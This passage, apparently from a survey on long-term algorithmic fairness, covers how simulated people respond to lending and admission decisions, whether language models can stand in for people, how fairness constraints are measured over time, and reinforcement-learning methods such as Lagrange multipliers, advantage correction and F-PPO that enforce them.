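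Whether the bank was biased made no significant difference by itself to how long players kept applying, but the effect depended on which group they were in. Players in the disfavoured group applied for about 0.7 fewer rounds than players facing the even-handed bank, after adjusting for their attitude to risk. A second experiment held the players' own chances fixed and varied only how the bank treated the other group. Players' decisions to stay or leave depended mainly on their own prospects, although the other group's treatment affected how fair they thought the bank was.

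This supports the part of the opt-out rule that responds to a person's own refusals. It gives much less support to the peer signal, which can drive people out because of what happened to others. But the players saw statistics about strangers in an arbitrary colour group, and news from friends might influence people more. A modeller could run the simulation with and without the signal to see how much of the exit depends on it. In other lending models, a whole group's application rate follows its past approvals, so the question doesn't arise.

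### Qualifications that rise or fall after acceptance

Zhang and colleagues leave participation fixed and ask what a decision does to a person's qualification. Their rule consists of four probabilities for each group. T₁₁ is the chance that a qualified person whom the institution accepts will be qualified next round, and T₁₀ is the chance for a qualified person whom it refuses. T₀₁ and T₀₀ are the same chances for unqualified people. If q is the share of the group that is qualified now, the share next round is

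q′ = q × g₁ + (1 − q) × g₀

where g₁ is the average of T₁₁ and T₁₀, weighted by how many qualified people the institution accepts and refuses, and g₀ is the corresponding average of T₀₁ and T₀₀ for unqualified people.

Acceptance can raise or lower these chances. A loan or a job may give someone resources and encouragement, which makes T₁₁ larger than T₁₀ and T₀₁ larger than T₀₀. Zhang and colleagues call this the "leg-up" effect. But people who have already succeeded may stop trying, which reverses both inequalities. Zhang and colleagues call this "lack of motivation".

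An invented example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and group A is twice as large as group B. In both groups, 50% of qualified applicants have a high score, 40% a middle score and 10% a low score. Among unqualified applicants, 10% have a high score, 40% a middle score and 50% a low score. The lender gains as much from a qualified borrower as it loses on an unqualified one, so it accepts any score at which more than half of applicants are qualified.

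Middle scores are equally common among qualified and unqualified people, so the share of middle scorers who are qualified is the same as in the group as a whole, 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Without a constraint, the lender accepts high and middle scores in group A but only high scores in group B. It then approves 90% of qualified people in group A and 50% in group B, which violates equal opportunity because these true positive rates must be equal. Because group A is larger, the cheapest way for the lender to comply is to accept middle scores in both groups, which raises group B's true positive rate to 90%.

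The only remaining question is how acceptance affects people. In the table, acceptance raises a person's chance of being qualified in the next round by ten percentage points in one version and lowers it by ten in the other. In both versions, group B stays at exactly 40% until the constraint is introduced.

| Group B | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁₁ (qualified, accepted) | 75% | 65% |
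| T₁₀ (qualified, refused) | 65% | 75% |
| T₀₁ (unqualified, accepted) | 29% | 11% |
| T₀₀ (unqualified, refused) | 19% | 21% |
| Qualified share without the constraint | 40% | 40% |
| One round after the constraint | 44% | 36% |
| In the long run | 48% | 32% |
| Long-run gap to group A | 12 points | 28 points |

Group A's four chances are higher than group B's by 6 points in the leg-up version and by 14 in the other, which keeps group A at 60% throughout both. In the leg-up version, g₁ = 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 65% = 74% and g₀ = 0.5 × 29% + 0.5 × 19% = 24%, so the first-round figure is q′ = 0.4 × 74% + 0.6 × 24% = 44%. The same constraint, on the same people with the same scores, narrows a 20-point gap to 12 points under the leg-up rule and widens it to 28 under the other.

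Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the groups have the same score distributions but different transition chances, and the system has a single resting point, then demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the long-run gap under the leg-up effect and never narrow it under lack of motivation. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases. When the score distributions also differ, demographic parity can turn the advantaged group into the disadvantaged one, and either constraint can create a gap between two groups that would have become equal without it.

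Zhang and colleagues also asked when a lender could make the groups equal by choosing a separate cut-off for each. In the leg-up example, group B's long-run share ranges from 35% if the lender refuses everyone to 54% if it accepts everyone, while group A's ranges from 46% to 65%. These ranges overlap, so equality at around 50% is possible. Under lack of motivation, group B's share cannot exceed 46% and group A's cannot fall below 54%, so no pair of cut-offs can close the gap. Closing it requires changing the transition chances themselves, for example by supporting people after a decision. They proved that raising any of the four chances raises the group's long-run share.

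In a simulation built on the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate kept oscillating over the long run in 29% of the sets of transition probabilities that satisfied the lack-of-motivation condition, and in none that satisfied the leg-up condition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. A study that uses this rule should therefore report results for both conditions unless there is evidence for one of them.

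### Who inspires the next applicants

Acceptance can also affect people who haven't applied yet. Puranik and colleagues modelled several universities or companies that choose from the same pool of applicants. Every applicant ranks the institutions in the same order, so the top institution picks first and the others choose from whoever is left. Each institution wants high scores but pays a penalty as the minority share of its admissions moves away from a target. Under *plain reinforcement*, the minority share m of the applicant pool follows

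m′ = m + η × (a − m)

where a is the minority share of everyone admitted and η sets the speed of change. If 25% of applicants and 33% of admitted people belong to the minority and η is 0.5, the next pool will be 29% minority.

*Role-model reinforcement* replaces a with the minority share among each institution's highest scorers, averaged across institutions in proportion to their size. It is based on the idea that people follow those who do well after admission, with admission scores used as a proxy for later success. If the minority makes up 33% of admissions but only 20% of these role models, its share of the next pool falls from 25% to 22.5%.

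Puranik and colleagues tested both rules with three institutions that together admit 35% of applicants. The minority began at 25% of the pool, the target was 40%, and both groups had the same distribution of scores. Under plain reinforcement, the minority share rose to the target. They proved that this happens for any positive weight on fairness if the score distributions are identical and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. When only people above their institution's median score counted as role models, the minority share fell over time until the group had almost disappeared from the pool.

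The decline occurs because the institutions choose one after another. To approach the target, the top institution admits more of the minority's best applicants than it would on scores alone, which leaves fewer strong minority candidates for the second and third institutions. These two still admit minority applicants to approach the target, but those applicants tend to score in the lower half of each institution's intake, so few count as role models. With a single institution this decline doesn't occur, and at worst an extremely high bar for role models leaves the pool unchanged.

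In the simulation, a central coordinator who chose all the admissions together could reverse the decline. So could a lower bar for role models, which Puranik and colleagues interpret as institutions helping more of the people they admit to succeed. But if support after admission matters so much, the rule is weak because admission scores are a poor way to identify role models. They also note that these scores often don't predict success.

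The imitation rule makes nearly the opposite assumption about who inspires others. Heidari and colleagues let anyone with a better prediction be a role model, including people who owe that prediction to the fairness constraint, whereas in Puranik and colleagues' model those people often don't count as role models. A modeller who wants role models in a simulation has to find out which assumption is closer to the truth in the setting being simulated.

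### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers now ask a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how a person would respond. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a labour-market simulation, uses ordinary rules for the market but has a language model choose each employed worker's action from four options: resist, migrate, upgrade or exit. The prompts turn numbers into short narratives. The prompt for a worker with medium exposure to AI includes the line "You're worried but not yet panicking." This makes the situation easier for the model to interpret, but it also specifies how the worker feels, so the researcher has still written part of the response rule.

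Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) studied automated decisions more directly in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulating 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loans. Each person gave their profile to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, asked how to divide their effort among features such as education and computer skills, and followed the advice. The language model had no access to the decision rule. Xie and colleagues compared the results with the standard theoretical response, in which people choose the effort vector e that maximises their estimated gain in score minus an effort penalty of ½‖e‖².

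In hiring, the theoretical applicants put almost all their effort into computer skills. The language models' advice divided effort more evenly between computer skills and education, and varied from person to person. The average score rose by 0.273 for the theoretical applicants, 0.212 with GPT-4o, 0.160 with GPT-4.1 and 0.312 with GPT-5. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory remains a reasonable model of people who follow such advice.

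Their loan results don't fit that conclusion. The theoretical response raised the average score by 0.095, but none of the three models raised it by more than 0.010. The fairness result is also weaker than it sounds, because Xie and colleagues report that in each of 15 comparisons *at least one* of the three models came within 0.03 of the theoretical gap between groups. Individual models could be much further away. In one public-assistance comparison, the gap was 0.104 in theory and −0.145 with GPT-4o, so the advantage switched to the other age group. A study that used only one language model could have reached the opposite conclusion about who benefits.

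None of this shows how people behave without a chatbot, and Xie and colleagues leave the comparison with human subjects to future work. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave language models the demographic and psychological profiles of 1,017 people who had taken part in an experiment on punishing unfairness, which brought the models' patterns of emotion and behaviour closer to the participants'. But *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people are less averse to losses than humans and discount the future more heavily. In a lending simulation, applicants who discounted the future too heavily would invest too little in their qualifications after a refusal.

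Language models also tend to produce simulated people who are too similar. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a review in which most studies that measured behavioural variation found less of it than in human populations. This is a serious problem for an agent-based model, since variety among people is one of the main reasons to simulate individuals. If every refused applicant has roughly the same patience, a group will leave all at once instead of shrinking gradually.

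A language model's answers can be believable without matching how people would respond. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that researchers often validate these simulations by arguing that they resemble human behaviour, and in the worst cases by asking a language model to rate its own believability. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that people simulated this way are too detailed to work as an abstraction and too artificial to explain behaviour. This objection is persuasive here because a researcher using Zhang and colleagues' rule can change one transition probability and see the gap widen, whereas a language model has no such number to change.

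Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game would make a direct test fairly easy, because it has fixed rules, known approval rates and a record of when 809 people quit. A researcher could give language models the same profiles and sequence of decisions, then check whether they leave at similar times, vary as much as the people did, and react more to their own prospects than to the treatment of the other group.

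## Choosing what the fairness constraint measures and over what period

When simulated people change from round to round, "equal opportunity" can mean several different constraints. The researcher has to decide whether to compare the lender's decisions or people's later outcomes, whether to compare them at every step or over the whole run, and whether to count people who never apply.

| Option | Quantity to equalise across groups |
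|---|---|
| Decisions | qualified applicants approved ÷ qualified applicants (the true positive rate) |
| Outcomes | mean wealth, credit score or qualification |
| Each step | the chosen quantity at step t, for every t |
| Whole period | numerator summed over all steps ÷ denominator summed over all steps |
| Applicants | approvals ÷ applicants |
| Everyone | approvals ÷ members of the group |

Researchers can combine these options, for instance by comparing the mean wealth of all group members at the last step.

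### Decisions or outcomes

The main argument for measuring decisions is that the lender controls them. A group's wealth also depends on wages, illness and other lenders. It may also take decades to learn whether a borrower defaults, as Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks point out in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*.

Decisions can satisfy a fairness constraint and still leave people very unequal. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, describe a bank that approves only wealthy applicants. It makes few mistakes, because wealthy borrowers can repay from other income if their investment fails. If nobody else would repay, the bank's true positive rate is 100% in every group, yet people from poor families never get the loan that might have made them creditworthy.

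An outcome constraint targets this later inequality directly. The simplest version requires equal mean wealth. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, compare how much each group gains instead. For group s, the total gain is

V(s) = expected value of g(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + … + g(x_T, x_T₊₁)

where xₜ is a person's qualification at step t and g is the gain from one step to the next. Their constraint, *qualification gain parity*, requires V to be the same in both groups. If the groups start at 60 and 40 and each gains 10 points, the constraint holds and the gap is still 20 points. A researcher who wants the gap to close has to equalise levels, not gains.

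Lear and Zhang also estimate how much of a difference in gains comes from the lender. Using a hypothetical rule that refuses everyone as a baseline, they split the difference into the immediate effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through people's later qualifications, and a remainder due to the environment. This partly answers the objection that outcomes are beyond the lender's control, but the accuracy of the split depends on the rule used to model people's responses.

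Comparing group averages can also miss differences, because two groups can have the same mean score even if one has many more very high and very low scorers. *Equal Improvability* (2022) measures long-term unfairness by the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions, which can be large even when the means are equal. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In one of the paper's simulations, imposing equal opportunity increased long-term unfairness.

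The researcher must also choose which outcome to measure. In a lending simulation, Google compared a lender bound by equal opportunity with one that pursued only profit. The constrained lender widened the gap in credit scores but gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans. Whether the constraint appears to help that group therefore depends on whether welfare is measured by credit scores or by access to credit.

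### Each step or the whole period

Meeting a fairness constraint at every step doesn't guarantee equality overall. For example, a bank could approve the same share of qualified applicants from both groups each year and still approve different shares over the whole period.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: qualified applicants | 100 | 300 |
| Year 1: approved | 50 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
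| Year 2: qualified applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Year 2: approved | 270 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Both years: approved | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Most of group B's applicants came in the year when the bank was strict. This produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data changes or disappears when the parts are combined. Google found the same effect in its lending simulation, where equal true positive rates at each step did not produce equal rates over the whole run.

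Whether the 20-point gap is unfair depends on why the groups applied at different times. If the refusals in year 1 discouraged group B from coming back, the bank is partly responsible for the gap. If the timing had an outside cause, such as a factory closure, the yearly rates describe the bank's conduct better, because every qualified applicant had the same chance as anyone else who applied that year.

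Equal totals can be misleading too. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The staggered plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The parallel plan sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the staggered plan country B waits two months for its first one.

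Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four ways to time the check. *Long-term* fairness is checked only at the end of the run, *periodic* fairness at fixed intervals, *anytime* fairness at every step, and *bounded* fairness whenever some condition is met, such as the delivery of another million doses. Under the staggered plan, the difference between the countries' running totals is 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two, 20,000 after three and zero after four. Checking every two months would therefore detect the gap at its widest, while checking only at the end would detect no gap.

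Checking running totals at every step would catch both problems, since the bank's gap shows up after year 2 and the vaccine gap after month 1. But the learner would then have to know the history as well as the current situation. According to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), judging fairness separately at each step ignores long-term equity, and remembering the full history can be computationally infeasible. The paper proposes a memory in which older allocations count for less.

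That compromise can distort the comparison. Suppose the weight of a dose halves every month. At the end of the staggered plan, country A's discounted total is 7,500 doses and country B's is 30,000. A planner relying on these figures would send the next shipment to country A, although both countries have received the same number of doses and country A received its doses earlier.

### Equal Long-term Benefit Rate

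Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, developed a constraint on whole-period totals that a reinforcement learning algorithm can use in training. At each step, every group has a *supply* S and a *demand* D. For equal opportunity, supply is the number of qualified applicants the lender approves, and demand is the number of qualified applicants. For demographic parity, they are the number of approvals and the number of applicants. A group's Long-term Benefit Rate is

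(S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …) / (D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

where γ discounts the future and each sum is an average over possible runs. The bias, b, is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, and the constraint keeps b below a threshold. In the two-year bank example, with γ at 1, b is 0.20. For a run of only one step, the rate is the ordinary one-off measure.

Several earlier methods computed a ratio for each group at each step, such as its approval rate, and then added up the gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues show that this can hide bias. In their example, a bank refuses its only blue applicant and all 100 red applicants at one step, then approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one at the next. The gaps add up to zero because the approval rates are equal at each step, yet the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones. Dividing each group's total approvals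 by its total applicants, and then taking the gap, gives a bias of 99/101, or about 0.98.

Adding up ratios also makes a person's weight depend on how many others from their group apply at the same time. Each of the 100 red applicants accounts for a hundredth of their group's rate, while the lone red applicant accounts for all of it. A bank that will approve only one red applicant can therefore report no bias by approving the lone applicant, but not by approving one of the 100. Xu and colleagues call this *temporal discrimination*. A ratio of sums removes it completely only if γ is 1. With γ at 0.99, an applicant who arrives 100 steps later counts about 37% as much.

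The training objective is the learner's total reward minus αb², where α sets the weight on fairness. Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve a decision rule by estimating a *policy gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the rule so that some total over the run increases. They can do this for anything that adds up step by step, such as profit, supply or demand, but a ratio of two totals doesn't add up in this way. Xu and colleagues solved the problem with the quotient rule from calculus:

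∇(S/D) = ∇S/D − S∇D/D²

Here S and D are a group's totals over the run, and ∇ is the gradient. Standard methods can estimate everything on the right-hand side.

In practice, the algorithm works with *advantages*. An action's advantage, Adv, is how much more of some total it brings than the rule's average action in the same situation. For each group, the algorithm combines the advantages in supply and demand into the action's effect on the benefit rate:

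T = Adv(S)/D − S × Adv(D)/D²

With two groups whose benefit rates are z₁ and z₂, the fairness-aware advantage is

Adv(reward) − 2α(z₁ − z₂)(T₁ − T₂)

If group 1 is ahead, an action that helps group 2 catch up gets extra credit. A standard training algorithm can then use this number in place of the usual advantage. With more than two groups, only the highest and lowest would affect b, so the method uses a smoothed version that every group affects. With five groups and the setting used in the experiments, the smoothed bias exceeds the true bias by at most 0.16.

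Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending, vaccination in a social network, and the allocation of monitoring effort among five sites where incidents occur. They compared it with three baselines: one that optimizes reward alone, one that subtracts past bias from the reward, and one that adjusts the advantage for bias at the next step only. In lending, their method's bias was 0.02, 87.5% lower than with the reward-only baseline and over 75% lower than with the other two. In vaccination, its bias was 0.01 and it earned as much reward as the reward-only baseline. The baseline that subtracts past bias had the same bias but earned much less reward. In the monitoring task, their method had both the lowest bias and the highest reward.

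The vaccination and monitoring results come from versions of the tasks that Xu and colleagues had made harder. In the original vaccination task, all three fairness methods had almost the same low bias, and in the original monitoring task, even the learner that ignored fairness had a bias of only about 0.05. The advantage over simpler methods therefore depends on the problem.

A more serious weakness is that the benefit rate can rise because demand shrinks. In the two-year bank example, approving one more qualified person from group B raises its rate by 0.0025. If someone the bank would have refused stops being qualified, the rate rises by 0.0015, from 240/400 to 240/399. The learner gets 60% as much credit for losing a qualified applicant as for approving one. In the lending experiment, the method reduced bias partly by lowering the number of qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group,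 although Xu and colleagues describe the decline as mild. They suggest adding a reward for keeping that number up.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found a similar problem in a measure that divides the number of qualified people the lender refuses by the size of the whole group. If 20 people in a group of 100 are qualified but refused, and refusal leaves five of them no longer qualified, the measure improves from 20% to 15% because the lender has harmed those five. This can happen if a refusal damages people's qualifications more than a default does. Anyone using either measure should also report how many people in each group are qualified.

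### Applicants or everyone

Fairness measures based on decisions usually cover only people who apply. This is reasonable, since a lender has no data on anyone else and many people don't want a loan. But the measure becomes misleading when the lender's decisions affect who applies.

Palit and colleagues trained a lender with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates between men and women. The share of women who received a loan in each training period peaked early, at around 5 to 7%, and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share kept rising. The lender still treated qualified applicants of both sexes alike, but fewer and fewer women were applying.

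A measure that covers everyone includes this effect, because

loans ÷ group members = (applicants ÷ group members) × (loans ÷ applicants)

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 qualified members. 800 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for a loan, and the bank approves 75% of the applicants from each group. The gap in approval rates among applicants is zero, but 60% of all qualified people in group A get a loan compared with 15% in group B, a gap of 45 percentage points.

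However, this measure makes the lender responsible for people not applying, whatever their reason. If only 200 people in group B want a loan, the lender can close the gap only by turning away qualified people from group A. A reasonable compromise is to count current applicants together with anyone who stopped applying after a refusal. In a simulation with an opt-out rule, such as the one by Dankloff and colleagues, the researcher knows who these people are, but a real lender sees only that a former applicant hasn't returned.

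### The gap, the worst-off group or the total

The researcher also has to combine the groups' results into one number. If u_A and u_B are the two results, the learner can minimise the gap |u_A − u_B|, maximise the worse-off group's result min(u_A, u_B), or maximise the total u_A + u_B. The second objective is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Palit and colleagues apply all three to true positive rates and mean wealth.

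The choice matters even with only two groups. Suppose a lender can use one of three decision rules, which lead to these levels of mean wealth, in thousands of dollars:

| Decision rule | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | **0** | 50 | 100 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | 10 | **60** | 130 |
| Z | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | **140** |

Minimising the gap selects X, although both groups are poorer under X than under Y. Maximising the total selects Z, which is the worst rule for group B. Maximising the worse-off group's result selects Y, but would do so whether group A had 70 or 700. Multiplying the two groups' results, which Alamdari and colleagues list as *Nash welfare*, gives 2,500 for X, 4,200 for Y and 4,000 for Z, so it also selects Y. Unlike the worst-off objective, it gives some credit for gains to either group.

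A learner that also pursues profit has a reason to avoid rules like X, but a gap penalty can still make it stricter with the advantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues proved this for a lender that sets a separate cut-off for each of two groups, using data from before its decisions have changed anyone. Increasing the weight on the gap never makes the lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group, but it may make the lender accept fewer from the advantaged one. Increasing the weight on the worst-off group never lowers either group's acceptance rate.

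The extra loans may even pay for themselves once people respond. Suppose that approving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group makes them, on average, less costly to the lender in the next round than refusing them would. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that, under the worst-off objective, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could then switch to a fairer rule that lowers its losses, improves fairness or does both, without worsening either. Under the gap objective, the lender's savings on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its extra losses on the advantaged group.

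These results favour the worst-off objective, but it can be harder to learn from. Palit and colleagues note that this objective does not depend on the better-off group's result, so the learner gets no signal when that group pulls further ahead. In their simulations, penalising the wealth gap came closest to eliminating it.

### Equality at the end and the path to it

Fazelpour and colleagues argue that justice concerns the whole path a society takes, not only the state it reaches. Social systems keep changing, so any end state is temporary, and in a simulation it is just the point where the researcher stops the run. They also reject the assumption that injustices along the way are acceptable as part of a transition.

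Fazelpour and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by the political theorist Jon Elster, who doubts that anyone can predict the consequences of such policies. Elster would focus on the decision procedure instead, removing known biases from it and generally accepting the results. They reply that people still have to examine outcomes to know when to overrule a procedure, and that calling something a bias presupposes some idea of a good decision.

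We can test their argument on a policy that reaches equality by making one group worse off for years. In an invented example, a steady policy and a detour policy both bring the two groups to a mean wealth of 60. Under the detour policy, the lender rejects many good applicants from group A for five years and then makes up for it.

| Mean wealth | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy, group A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
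| Steady policy, group B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Detour policy, group A | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Detour policy, group B | 40 | 50 | 60 |

At year 10, the steady policy and the detour produce the same gap between groups, the same wealth for the worst-off group and the same total wealth, so judging only the end state misses group A's earlier loss. Checking the gap more often makes the evaluation worse. At year 5 the gap is 10 under the steady policy and zero under the detour, so the detour looks fairer even though group A's loss helps nobody. To detect the harm, the researcher has to track each group's wealth over time as well as the gap.

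The steady policy also has the higher total wealth when summed over the three dates, at 330 against 320 for the detour. Fazelpour and colleagues deny that the value of a path is just the sum of its moments, but a sum is enough for this example. Their objection is stronger when the loss makes a later gain possible. If group B could reach 60 only because the lender diverted money from group A, the researcher has to weigh harm to some people now against benefits to others later. A short-term loss may also produce knowledge that improves later decisions, as in a clinical trial. Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general rule for such trade-offs, so a modeller can use their argument to decide what to examine but not how to score it.

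One way to build the argument into a constraint is to set a floor:

u_g(t) ≥ baseline_g(t) for every group g and step t

The baseline comes from rerunning the simulation with the same population and a comparison rule. If the steady policy is the comparison rule, the detour fails this test. But if group A owes its baseline wealth to years of favourable treatment, a floor set at the baseline preserves that unfair advantage.

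It also matters whether equality lasts without the constraint. Schwöbel and Remmers discuss quotas for women on company boards, which European countries usually set as targets to meet within a few years rather than as rules for each appointment. They argue that a quota hasn't succeeded if parity depends on applying it forever, because women's chances of qualifying for these jobs haven't changed. A simulation can test this by removing the constraint once the groups are equal and continuing the run.

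Finally, Fazelpour and colleagues consider how robust a path is. A policy that gets close to equality under many conditions may be better than one that reaches it exactly only when everything goes to plan. This affects how a constraint should treat random variation between runs. In the policing model by Cruz Cortés and Ghosh, an even starting distribution of officers produced near-equality on average, but many runs were lopsided. The Long-term Benefit Rate could miss this, because it averages supply and demand over runs before comparing the groups. Alamdari and colleagues score each run separately, then average the scores. If the score is the size of the gap between groups, unfairness to one group in one run can't cancel out unfairness to the other group in another.

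## Training the decision rule inside the simulation

With the response rules and the constraint written down, the researcher can train the learner by running the simulation many times and adjusting the decision rule after each batch of runs. The usual statement of this task is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a limit on a second total to the problem of maximising reward. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, write it as

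maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H] ≥ c

Here H is the number of steps in a run and r is the reward, such as the share of people the lender correctly approves. g is 1 minus the gap between groups, so a researcher who tolerates an average gap of 0.05 over 100 steps sets c to 95. The state is the make-up of the whole population, and the action is a pair of cut-offs, one for each group. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) points out that most definitions of fairness can be written as constraints, which lets researchers borrow methods used to enforce safety limits.

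One training cycle looks like this:

```
records ← empty
for each of E runs:
    create a fresh simulated population
    for t = 1 to T:
        s  ← what the learner can observe
        Δ  ← current gap between groups
        a  ← action drawn from the decision rule π(s)
        r  ← reward from carrying out a
        change the simulated people by the response rule
        Δ′ ← new gap between groups
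        add (s, a, r, Δ, Δ′) to records
for several small batches drawn from records:
    A ← advantage of each action, estimated from the rewards
    A ← A corrected for Δ and Δ′
    make actions with positive A more likely under π, the rest less likely
    improve the estimate of how much reward follows each state
```

Most of the methods below update the rule with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which limits how much the rule changes in one cycle. With a limit of 20%, if the rule approved an applicant with probability 0.50, raising that probability above 0.60 in one cycle brings no further gain. Small updates make sense here because the records describe a population that the old rule shaped.

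### Where fairness enters the training

The simplest method is a penalty in the reward. The learner receives r − ζ × max(0, Δ − ω), where Δ is the measured gap, ω is the gap the researcher tolerates, and ζ is the weight on fairness. With ω at 0.05 and ζ at 10, a gap of 0.25 reduces the reward by two at every step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this penalty, but someone has to choose ζ. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, warn that a poor choice can teach the learner to collect small, safe rewards and never achieve the overall goal. Because the right trade-off is hard to specify in advance, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) trains rules for several trade-offs and lets the people affected by the choice compare them.

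A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight that adjusts itself. After each cycle, the algorithm sets

ν ← max(0, ν + η × (Δ − ω))

where ν is the current weight on fairness and η sets the speed of adjustment. If η is 10 and ω is 0.05, a gap of 0.15 raises ν by 1 per cycle, and a gap of 0.03 lowers it by 0.2. The weight keeps rising until the learner complies. Yin and colleagues use an update of this kind with an upper limit on ν. They also test a cruder method, R-TD3, in which the weight on fairness rises on a fixed schedule from almost nothing at the first step of a run to everything at the last. This lets the learner accept a gap early on if that leads to a better population later.

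Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and correct the advantage:

A′ = β₀A + β₁ × min(0, ω − Δ) + β₂ × min(0, Δ − Δ′)

The last term applies only when Δ exceeds ω. If ω is 0.05 and an action widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.25, the second term is −0.15 and the third is −0.05, before weighting. If the action instead narrows the gap to 0.15, the third term is zero but the second is still −0.15.

As written, the second term cannot separate good actions from bad ones. The gap Δ is measured before the action, so every action in that situation incurs the same penalty, which on average does not affect the direction of a policy gradient. Valdrighi and colleagues, who reuse the term in their work on selective labels, replace Δ with Δ′ when the constraint concerns qualification rates, because an action cannot change the current gap in those rates. That leaves the third term to provide most of the fairness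 signal, and it covers only one step ahead. The Equal Long-term Benefit Rate avoids this limitation by using totals over the whole run.

Yu and colleagues present their correction as a way to enforce fairness without engineering the reward, but it still needs hand-picked weights that differ from task to task. The weights β₀, β₁ and β₂ are 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 in one of the two simulations described below, and 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 in the other.

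### F-PPO: fair decisions now and equal groups later

Constraining decisions at each step may not bring the groups closer together. Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) therefore treat short-term and long-term fairness as separate constraints in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*. They define short-term fairness as equal treatment of recent participants, such as the last 300 loan applicants, and long-term fairness as the groups ending up with the same distribution of features. Their algorithm, F-PPO, handles each constraint differently.

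The algorithm uses *action massaging* for short-term fairness. After the learner picks an action, the algorithm looks for an alternative that would leave a smaller short-term gap. It switches to the alternative only if the learner's probabilities for the two actions differ by less than a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the learner approves an applicant with probability 0.55, the difference from refusal is 0.10 and the algorithm may reverse the decision. At a probability of 0.90, the difference is 0.80 and the decision stands. The learner then trains on the altered decisions, so it gradually learns to choose the fairer actions itself.

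For long-term fairness, F-PPO measures the *1-Wasserstein distance* between the groups' feature distributions. This is the smallest average change in people's scores that would turn one distribution into the other. If group B's scores match group A's except that each is two points lower, the distance is 2. When the short-term gap is above its limit, the algorithm lowers the advantage of actions that increase the distance. When the gap is within the limit, it raises the advantage of actions that reduce the distance.

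Hu and colleagues justify the measure with a proof that a small distance limits unfairness under many decision rules. If a rule's approval probability changes by at most 0.1 per point of score, a distance of 2 limits the gap in approval rates to 20 percentage points. The proof covers only rules that ignore group membership and change smoothly with the score. It doesn't cover a lender with a sharp cut-off, because one point can take an applicant from certain refusal to certain approval. It also doesn't cover rules that use the applicant's group, which Hu and colleagues generally allow.

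### Monitoring sites and vaccinating a network

Both teams tested their methods on *attention allocation*, one of the small environments in Google's toolkit. The learner divides a fixed number of inspectors, or units of attention, among several sites where incidents occur at random. Each unit can catch one incident. A site's incident rate rises by 0.1 after a step without attention and falls by 0.1 for each unit it receives. In Yu and colleagues' version, the learner gains a reward of 1 for each incident found and loses 0.25 for each one missed. The gap is the largest difference between any two sites in the share of incidents found so far.

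The experiment had ten trials with six units and five sites, then ten more with ten sites. Three of the learners used PPO, one with no fairness term, one with a reward penalty, and one with the advantage correction. The fourth used *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), an algorithm built for constrained decision processes. They were compared with a hand-written greedy rule that sends each unit to the site where it is most likely to catch something.

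With five sites, all three PPO learners got more reward than the greedy rule, and the penalty and the advantage correction did about equally well. CPO scored badly because it drove incident rates to zero early on, and the reward comes from finding incidents. By comparison, a site with one inspector and an average of one incident per step yields a reward of about 0.54 per step. The learners with the highest rewards kept incidents going at a level they could handle, which is not the purpose of a real inspectorate.

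With ten sites, the greedy rule failed because it concentrated units on the worst sites while incident rates climbed out of control at the others. Placing the six units at six different sites lowers six rates and raises four, so the total falls by 0.2. Placing two units at each of three sites lowers the total by 0.6 at those sites but raises it by 0.7 at the other seven, so it grows by 0.1. With five sites, the total falls however the learner divides the units, as long as no rate has reached zero.

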